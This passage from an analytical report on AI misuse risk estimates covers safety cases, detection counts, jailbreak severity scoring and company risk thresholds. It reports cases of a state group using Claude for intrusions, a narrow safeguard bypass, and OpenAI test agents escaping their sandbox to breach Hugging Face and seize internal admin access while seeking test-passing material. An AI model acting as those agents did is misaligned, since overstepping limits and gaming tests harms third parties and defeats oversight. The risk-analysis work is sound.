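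The restriction to **one modelled route** is the hardest to defend. In the two-route example, route B caused only 80 of the original 480 deaths, so an expert might reasonably have left it out. After route A was closed and everyone switched to B, B caused all 400 deaths. A developer who claims that only one route matters therefore has to show that this will still be true when safeguards block that route.

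Only some kinds of displacement add risk. A person who gives up on the assistant and goes back to older methods adds none, because they would have used those methods anyway. But the risk does increase if someone finds biological questions blocked and gets the assistant's help with a computer attack instead. This could easily happen if a company protects one domain much better than another.

An estimate that assumes a fixed number of attempts can be too low or too high, because an assistant can attract new attackers but can also deter some, for example if they fear that the company will report them. Brown and Cox observe that deterrence has no role in the analysis of reactor accidents but is important in security.

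Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough, while the uplift model assumes that attempts start evenly throughout the year. If jailbreaks work on an assistant for 40 days a year, someone who starts on a random day will probably find that none works, but someone who watches for jailbreaks can always wait for a day when one does.

A developer that hosts its own model also has advantages that DHS lacked. DHS relied on incomplete intelligence about hidden groups and revised its assessment every two years. After tightening safeguards in one domain, the developer can check whether suspicious requests increase in another and respond within days. Some of an attacker's research also takes place on the developer's servers, where each failed attempt to get past a classifier leaves a record.

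The company can therefore start with a rough guess about displacement and correct it, provided that it can do so in less time than attackers need to prepare. But it sees only its own users. If suspicious requests fall by half, the people behind them may have given up, moved to a competitor's model, or found wording that the classifier doesn't recognise.

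## Misuse and safeguard failures seen in deployed systems

Once an assistant is in use, the developer can compare the attackers in its threat model with the people who actually try to misuse the assistant. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) treats this as the last of three stages in judging how likely a malicious use is. At the plausibility stage, testers find out whether a system can do the harmful thing, usually by red-teaming. At the performance stage, researchers measure how well the system does it and whether it outperforms other tools, as the laboratory trial did. At the observed-use stage, investigators look for people who are already using the system this way.

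The last stage matters because analysts often guess wrong about their opponents. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that published encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. According to Goldstein and Sastry, the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to avoid detection. Goldstein and Sastry want investigators to establish who uses a system, for what purpose and how often. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 provide good evidence about the users and their purposes, but almost none about frequency.

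### A state-sponsored group that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to break into organisations' computers. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

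Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It made the case public on 13 November, about two months after detecting the operation. It did not say when the operation began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group went unnoticed.

Anthropic describes these attackers as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so calculations limited to novices, such as that of Clymer and colleagues, do not cover them. Righetti's bioterrorism model also leaves out states. Developers can choose to include them, as Murray and colleagues do by listing state espionage among their nine kinds of computer attack. But a developer who adds states needs new evidence about them, because a red team that is more skilled than novices may be less skilled than a state's hackers.

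The campaign also fits badly with the uplift model's measure of effort. The worked example assumed three requests a day, whereas at its busiest GTG-1002 had Claude performing several operations per second. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. In one stage Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. When so little of the work takes the attacker's own time, a safeguard that adds a few hours of one-time effort may hardly slow the campaign.

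None of this shows how much risk Claude added. State-sponsored groups broke into companies before they had AI, and nobody knows how many of these intrusions GTG-1002 would have managed without it. Claude also made extra work for the operators, who had to check its results because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. That may be true, but professionals ran this campaign, so it is weak evidence of what less experienced groups could do.

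### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company considered too good at hacking for general release, but has much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

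Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m., barring the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

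Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. Others doubted that it applied to a model that people use remotely and never download.

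Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could write the same demonstration. Help that attackers can get elsewhere is already part of the baseline, so on this evidence the bypass added little risk.

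Many outside specialists took Anthropic's side. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that about 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request, argued that defenders need the same capability every day. The trade publication Techzine called the bypass minor at most, though it admitted knowing little about the details. A senior official, however, told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

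Anthropic has the stronger argument on the public evidence, because it made a specific claim about other models that anyone with access to them could check. However, it ran the comparison itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. The comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and someone else might have obtained more with the same bypass.

The thousands of hours of testing had little bearing on the decision that took the model offline. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and that remained true, but the government acted on a narrow one. A company that measures only how hard universal jailbreaks are to find has no estimate for narrow ones, which outsiders are most likely to find first.

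The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cites a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though that figure doesn't cover variations people might try next.

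The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. Moussouris had written that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but right that blocking it would hinder some legitimate work.

Anthropic also set up a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks and a team to watch for reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria:

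- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people can obtain it

All four would help someone estimate added risk. However, the scale gives scores instead of probabilities, so a company can use it to decide which jailbreak to fix first but not to determine whether the total risk is below T.

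### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved no malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the classifiers that protect its public products to measure the models' full ability. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. They got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for material that would help them pass the test.

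The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that they gained administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part.

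OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. These dates come from its own OpenAI technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on duty decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut it down |
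| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were probably responsible, and stops the tests |

OpenAI therefore recognised the breach a week after it ended. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then, according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so the public account of the earlier warnings depends mainly on OpenAI.

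### What remains of two premises from 2025

In their 2025 safety case, Clymer and colleagues assumed that the assistant could raise risk above the threshold T only by helping novices, and that it could not cause large-scale harm without a human attacker.

GTG-1002 weakens the first premise without refuting it. Experienced attackers do use these assistants, so a developer whose safety argument leaves them out now has to explain why. But the premise allows some harm by other routes, as long as it doesn't push the added risk above T. Anthropic's report doesn't establish that the added risk exceeded T, because it doesn't estimate the damage from the successful intrusions or how much of that damage the group would have done anyway.

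The second premise is weaker, at least for computer attacks. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's production systems with nobody directing them. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing, so the cause wasn't specific to OpenAI.

Still, the breach does not prove the premise false for a hosted assistant. The known damage was well short of a large-scale disaster. The agents were told to find and exploit vulnerabilities, although not in Hugging Face's systems, and they worked without the safeguards of a public product. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack the test infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

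A 100-fold reduction in the breakout rate is less reassuring for a product with many users. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents broke out in one of every 1,000 test runs and in one of every 100,000 comparable sessions with the public product. A million such sessions would still produce about ten breakouts. Most people don't ask ChatGPT to hack anything, so a developer would need to know how many sessions resemble the test to estimate the number of breakouts.

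The premise is more plausible for biological weapons, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. A developer could keep the premise in the part of the safety case about biological weapons and replace it in the part about cyberattacks.

The breach also weakens a third premise, that the safeguards will stay in place. This premise rests partly on a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data. However, a safety case that considers only outsiders does not cover a model under test that gains control of the company's systems.

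### Why a count of detected cases isn't a rate

It's tempting to use cases like GTG-1002 to estimate the number of attempts per year, the input with the least evidence behind it. The difficulty is that a company counts only the cases it detects:

detected cases = attempts × share detected

A company that knows only the left-hand side can't work out either factor on the right. Suppose that it detects 10 cases one year and 30 the next:

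| | Attempts | Share detected | Detected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Second year, if misuse tripled | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Second year, if detection improved | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Second year, if attackers also learned to hide | 600 | 5% | 30 |

The same rise in detected cases could mean that misuse tripled, stayed the same, or grew sixfold. A count of zero isn't much more informative. By the rule of three, a year without a detected case gives an upper bound on attempts of 3 divided by the share detected, which is 30 if the company detects a tenth of attempts and 300 if it detects a hundredth.

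Detected cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Goldstein and Sastry warn of selection effects in observing behaviour that people want to keep secret. Anthropic says it eventually detected GTG-1002 because the group's activity was sustained. A group that worked slowly, through many accounts, might have stayed hidden. If so, a company that judges attackers by the ones it detects will underestimate how careful they are.

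Detection changes what attackers do. When a company publishes what it caught, other attackers can work out what to avoid. Banned users may move to other services, so the company's own count of misuse can fall even if total misuse does not. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only what people do with Claude.

Journalists, outside investigators and incident databases can fill some of these gaps, but they also introduce errors. Porcaro writes that GTG-1002 tried to compromise American government systems, whereas Anthropic's report mentions only government agencies "across multiple countries". The number of entries in a database can also depend on how a company publishes its findings. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists one group under Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 under its September 2026 misuse report. The earlier report covered a single campaign, so the difference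 is not evidence that misuse grew.

A developer can estimate what share of attackers its monitoring team catches by having testers imitate attackers on the live system without telling the team. If the team catches 6 of 20 testers, it detects about 30 percent of attackers who behave like the testers.

Another method estimates the total number of cases by comparing two separate detection systems, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. If one system finds 20 cases, the other finds 15, and 5 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. Together the systems found 30 different cases, so both would have missed about 30 more. This works only if the systems detect cases independently. If both tend to miss patient attackers, the estimate is too low.

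Even a perfect count of misuse attempts would leave out most of what the risk calculation needs. A company sees users' requests, but often not what they do with the answers. One detected campaign with about 30 targets and a handful of successes isn't enough to estimate a general success rate, because the next group may be more or less skilled and may choose different targets.

### Monitoring and quick correction

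Proponents of the method can accept all this and reply that a company doesn't need a perfect forecast if it notices problems early and corrects them. Clymer and colleagues base their safety case on this idea, with a limit of one month. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in a similar way. It expects people to find jailbreaks, so it tries to make them narrow or expensive and relies on monitoring to shut down successful attacks. To support that monitoring, it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it says hurts its relations with customers. Goldstein and Sastry also point out that closer monitoring catches more misuse but intrudes further on users' privacy.

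The three incidents give some idea of how quickly companies notice and respond:

| Incident | Who noticed first | Delay before the developer knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | Not published | Bans during a ten-day investigation |
| Fable 5 bypass | Amazon | No more than about three days after release | Offline within five hours of the government's letter, back with a new classifier after 19 days |
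| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | 12 days after agents reached the internet, 7 days after the breach ended | Tests stopped the same day, most copies of the research model shut down within three more days |

All the developers responded in well under a month once they recognised these problems. They were slower and less reliable at detecting them, and in two of the three cases another company noticed first.

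The Hugging Face case also shows that an alert isn't enough. OpenAI's monitoring raised one on 27 June, but the people who read it didn't think it serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI understood what had happened 55 days after the first sign in May. A further month to respond would have brought the total to nearly three months.

OpenAI replies that the systems it uses in its public products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. It tested one of these systems on records from the incident and found that it flagged many of those actions. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI already knew the records contained an attack. On a live product, staff would have to pick out the same warnings from false alarms.

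Fixing a safeguard failure within a month stops only attacks that take longer than a month, and some take hours. If a jailbreak went unnoticed for 12 days, anyone who started a 13-hour cyberattack in the first 11 days could finish it.

Quick correction still helps against fast attacks when each one does limited damage. If a jailbreak lets criminals break into one business a day, fixing it in 2 days instead of 12 spares ten businesses. Quick correction fails when a single fast attack could do enough damage to exceed T, because the fix would come too late.

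Acting quickly on weak evidence also has a drawback. The US government acted on the Fable 5 finding within about a day and, according to Anthropic, had given the company only verbal evidence. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic and most outside specialists believe, users lost the model for 19 days for very little gain in safety. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases across the industry. A developer that waits for better evidence avoids false alarms but gives real attackers more time.

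The average of these response times may also underestimate the usual delay, because it includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. For slow projects, a developer could allow for this by adding a generous margin. No realistic margin would help with attacks that take hours, so there the developer has to depend on safeguards that work the first time.

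## How developers and regulators decide that risk is acceptable

In the example safety case, the company may release its assistant only if the estimated added risk is below a threshold T. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explain how the companies manage the most serious risks from their models, but neither public document gives a value for T. Both companies rely on assessors' judgement and on capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do for stricter rules to apply.

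### What the policies require

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm".

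That test can lead to a different decision from a threshold on expected harm. In the uplift model's worked example, the safeguarded assistant raises expected deaths from 13 to 26 a year because attacks succeed twice as often. Most people would call a doubling significant, so the assistant fails Anthropic's test, yet the 13 added deaths are below a threshold T of 20. If 1,000 people a year died without the assistant, a 5 percent increase would add 50 deaths and exceed T, though many people wouldn't call 5 percent significant.

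Anthropic addresses the recommendation to the whole industry. For its own models, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as they are now. It says it also expects to meet the industry standard but can't guarantee that. The company could keep its promise while the risk grew, for example if a new model helped attackers twice as much and the safeguards stayed the same.

An earlier version came closer to a threshold. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", but it didn't quantify those levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this wording implied a pause if the company couldn't meet the limit, although a footnote let Anthropic relax its measures if competitors didn't match them. Version 3.0 drops the implied pause.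 Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones determine the pace of development.

The new policy adds Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report must analyze the risk that remains after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy updates page that the reports "quantify risk" across all its deployed models, but the policy's list of required contents doesn't include a figure.

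OpenAI published its framework on 28 May 2026 to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then sorts models into tiers by capability. For example, a model reaches the second biological tier if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

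OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". As a precaution, it sometimes treats a model as having reached a tier when it can't rule that out. It also says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". This has the same form as a claim that risk is below T, but OpenAI gives no value for T, so nobody outside the company can check it.

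The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. These thresholds help define which events count, but not how often they may happen. An event that kills 1,000 people is over the threshold whether its yearly chance is one in ten, which comes to 100 expected deaths a year, or one in 10,000, which comes to 0.1. A test for single incidents can also miss harm that builds up from small ones. Most of the harm that Anterola and colleagues estimated for a highly capable public model came from common crimes such as phishing, few of which would cost $1 billion each.

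The European code organises the work into stages. In METR's (2025) sample framework, which is based mainly on the code's safety chapter, the developer identifies risks, analyses them, and then decides whether to accept them. OpenAI's framework follows the same order, and at the last stage OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. A written justification is easier to challenge later than an unexplained decision, even if it contains no number.

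### A threshold that a model reached

In August 2026, an upcoming OpenAI model called Astra might have met the critical level for hacking ability in the company's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI paused work on Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was also rewriting the policy, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds.

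OpenAI revised its limits just as its products reached them, which could reasonably worry a critic, but it tightened its controls at the same time and later held back another model, GPT‑6.1 Astra. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It now reviews safety before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, asking whether the "combined protections are sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access.

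A company can stop a release without a risk estimate. But outsiders can't tell from a word like "sufficient" whether a model passed easily or barely, or whether the next model faced the same standard. OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, which could make this clearer. However, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which covers training rather than release, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

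### Scoring jailbreaks from 0 to 3

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in autumn 2026. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the framework ranks successful jailbreaks for computer attacks to help companies decide which to fix first. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

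Each jailbreak gets four scores. The ends of the scales, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, are as follows:

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About as much help as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
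| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The framework groups these scores into severity and likelihood, then adds the results to give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how low and how high the other scores can go. A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but the company should handle it through its ordinary policies. The bypass that led to the suspension of Fable 5 would score zero for capability gain if, as Anthropic says, other public models could do the same things.

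These scores rank jailbreaks but don't measure how much they differ. A jailbreak that scores 2 for ease of discovery is easier to find than one that scores 1, but it might be twice as easy or 100 times as easy. Nobody has shown that every point multiplies risk by the same factor. If it did, adding scores would be a sound way to combine them, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

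Suppose that each extra point for discovery means ten times as many people find the jailbreak, and each extra point for capability gain means 100 times as much damage per person. One jailbreak scores 3 for gain and 1 for discovery, and another scores 1 for gain and 3 for discovery, so both total 4. The first does 10,000 times as much damage per person but reaches a hundredth as many people, so its total harm is 100 times greater. The Forum's special treatment of capability gain would probably give these two different ratings, but jailbreaks that differ on the other dimensions can still get the same total despite unequal harm.

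Even the likelihood scores don't measure the probability of an attack. A jailbreak that anyone can look up scores 3 for discovery, whether ten people want to misuse it or 10,000. The scores also cover only jailbreaks that someone has already found. A risk estimate requires knowing how many jailbreaks appear each year, including unreported ones, and how long each one works.

The baseline for capability gain also moves. If rivals release models that do the same thing without a jailbreak, a score of 2 can fall to 0 even though attackers can do just as much as before. A company therefore can't use a fall in its average score as evidence that the public is safer.

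The scale is still useful for its main purpose. A company can set a deadline for fixing jailbreaks at each rating, and companies can use the same terms to warn one another. They could also record how many people used each rated jailbreak, how long it lasted and what damage it did. With enough cases, a rating might correspond to a measured frequency, at least for reported jailbreaks.

### One threshold and five developers

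Suppose that a regulator decides that 20 added deaths a year is acceptable and applies this limit to each company separately. If five developers each use the full allowance and their effects add up, the total is

5 × 20 = 100 deaths a year

To keep the total at 20, each developer could add only 4. Williams and Freund count twelve companies that now have safety frameworks like Anthropic's. If each used a limit of 20, the total could reach 240, while splitting a total of 20 equally would leave each company less than 2. Applying the limit to each model instead of each company would favour companies that release many models. Anthropic's Risk Reports avoid this problem by covering all of a company's public models together.

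Real totals are harder to calculate because the same attackers can choose among the companies. In the worked example, one safeguarded assistant adds 13 deaths a year. Five companies with identical assistants could get any of these results:

| Attackers and baseline | Each developer reports | Sum of reports | Actual added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different attackers use each assistant; baseline has no AI | 13 | 65 | 65 |
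| The same 20 attackers use one assistant each; baseline has no AI | 13 | 65 | 13 |
| The same 20 attackers; baseline includes the other four assistants | 0 | 0 | 13 |

In the second row, a regulator who adds up the companies' reports overstates the harm fivefold. In the third row, every company truthfully reports that its own release makes no difference, so no report includes the 13 deaths.

The actual total can also be higher than the sum. An attacker who spreads suspicious requests over five assistants shows each company only a fifth of them, so bans may come later or not at all. If this defeated the safeguards completely, the same 20 attackers would cause 163 added deaths a year instead of 13, more than the 65 that the companies' reports add up to. A regulator would need evidence about how attackers combine services, and no company can get that evidence from its own records.

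### Total risk and the excuse of a weaker rival

The choice of baseline matters even more when companies have unequal safeguards. Suppose four of the five companies have the safeguards in the worked example and the fifth has none. If every attacker moves to the fifth company's assistant, the added risk is 163 deaths a year, however good the other companies' safeguards are. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the less extreme argument that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest models people can reach.

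Now a second company considers removing its safeguards. Its added risk is zero when measured against what attackers can already get, because they have an assistant that refuses nothing. Once both companies have removed their safeguards, neither would save anyone by restoring its own alone, but restoring both would save 150 lives a year. If the models are open-weight, restoring the safeguards may be impossible, since the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

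Anthropic uses the term marginal risk for the risk a company's models add to what other AI systems already pose. When the risk from the whole industry is high, its policy allows the company to rely partly on the argument that its own models add little risk. It must then use its Risk Report to compare itself with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

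OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline rules out this excuse for biological weapons, because help that wasn't available in 2021 still counts even if every competitor now offers it. However, such a baseline can overstate what one company's decision would achieve. If a rival with weaker safeguards is easily available, withdrawing a well-protected assistant might save nobody and leave its legitimate users worse off.

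A regulator needs to know how much risk AI has added in total, which a fixed baseline shows. A moving baseline shows what would change if this company acted alone. A developer that publishes only the moving-baseline figure makes a collective problem look like nobody's responsibility, so it should publish both. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question and suggests that companies might benefit from a common practice.

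### Benefits, and who accepts the risk

A fixed limit on harm doesn't account for benefits. Suppose the safeguarded assistant adds 13 deaths a year but helps doctors save 50 people. A company whose limit, T, is 10 deaths a year couldn't release it, even though more people would live if it did. Under its policy, Anthropic avoids this result by considering whether the benefits justify the risks. But a company could use this approach to justify almost any level of risk by claiming large enough benefits, and its estimate of future medical advances may be even less reliable than its estimate of misuse.

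Benefits should be measured against the same baseline as risks. If a company argues that its assistant adds little danger because attackers could use a competitor's, it should also estimate how many of the 50 patients the competitor's assistant would save. If it would save all of them, the release adds little danger but saves no additional lives, so those 50 lives can't justify it.

Even a correct total doesn't settle how to treat people who gain nothing. Users and shareholders get much of the benefit from an AI assistant, while someone who has never used it could die in an epidemic it helped to cause. People who take up a dangerous sport accept the risk in return for the enjoyment, but the potential victims of misuse haven't made any such choice. This is a reason to set T lower than people would for risks they take themselves.

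At present, companies mostly set their own limits. Even the companies' forum writes that deciding on acceptable tradeoffs requires "inclusive public discourse". OpenAI has taken a similar position on AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that whether to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices" about benefits and risks. By the same reasoning, it seems the public should also have a say in how much risk of an epidemic to accept.

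*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies set hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, as is done for nuclear facilities and biosafety laboratories. Agencies have a better claim than developers to choose the limit because they don't profit from a release. But the hazard levels are capability tiers, and an agency would still need some idea of T and the same uncertain estimates to judge whether its required safeguards were strict enough.

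### When the developer is also the judge

A developer has a lot of freedom in a calculation with many inputs. Suppose that an honest estimate is 60 added deaths a year, and that it comes from multiplying six factors. If the developer sets each factor 20 percent too low, the result is

60 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 16 deaths a year

The company now passes with a T of 20. Experts disagree so widely that a reviewer could hardly call any one of the six choices unreasonable. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff who hope to release a product may question the high figures more closely than the low ones.

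Replacing the calculation with a qualitative argument doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. In his view, a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. Williams and Freund view the policy more positively overall, but agree that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework".

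Strict thresholds also create a conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's old policy, admitting that a model had reached the next level could have required very expensive protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund report the company's argument that this gave it a reason not to make that admission. A company that no longer has to stop has less to lose from publishing an unwelcome risk estimate, which helps readers of its reports. But a candid report protects the public only if somebody acts on it.

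Internal assessors also depend on their employer. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The dispute is weak evidence that anything went wrong, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to find out even who assesses the risks.

### Outside review, published assumptions and audits

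The usual response to these objections is to bring in reviewers who don't gain from the conclusion. Under Anthropic's policy, neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be related to anyone who works there. The organisation's success also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and have 30 days to publish comments, including on whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

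Version 3.0 requires such a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The first condition is demanding because the model would have to compress two years of AI progress into one. A model could help a bioterrorist do serious harm long before that. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review in other cases and to approve the choice of reviewer. Under version 3.0, though, the chief executive and another senior official make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate, possibly before the review is finished.

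Qualified independent reviewers are scarce. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests models for AI developers, launched a public tracker of AI risks in December 2026. It pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes, and has a conflict-of-interest policy. These precautions are sensible, but the company also wants private contracts from developers, so it still has some reason not to offend them. Its tests can measure how models respond to attacks but not how many people will attempt one, so they cover only part of the risk calculation.

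Publishing inputs that nobody can measure may help more than having them reviewed. If a company publishes its assumption of 20 attempts a year, a reader who thinks 60 is more realistic can redo the calculation. The reader could also see whether the company lowered the figure shortly before a release. Some details of biological threat models are too dangerous to publish, but a company can usually reveal the number of attempts it assumes without revealing how an attack would work.

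In audits such as those in Illinois's Senate Bill 315, an auditor with access to a company's records could find out whether it ran the tests it reported, left out bad results, or ignored its own experts. The audit wouldn't settle whether 20 attempts a year is a good guess, and an auditor can't say whether the risk is below T if neither the law nor the company states a value for T. Anthropic's yearly outside check has a similar limit, because it examines whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

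### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want companies to state how much risk would be too much (a risk threshold) and use that limit to help set capability thresholds. Because risk estimates are poor, they want companies to base release decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, and to let the estimates inform those decisions but not determine them. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define the risk thresholds.

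In the worked example, there are 13 deaths a year without AI and T is 20, so a model without safeguards could raise the total to 33, about 2.5 times the baseline. The developer would ask experts which test results suggest that novices would succeed 2.5 times as often, and would require safeguards for any model that scored higher. Staff could then compare each new model's scores with those results instead of arguing about expected deaths shortly before a launch.

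Anthropic and OpenAI have capability thresholds, but their policies don't give a risk limit from which someone could derive them, so readers can't tell whether a threshold is strict or lenient. Publishing a risk limit would let others criticize how much risk a developer accepts, even if the risk estimates remained poor.

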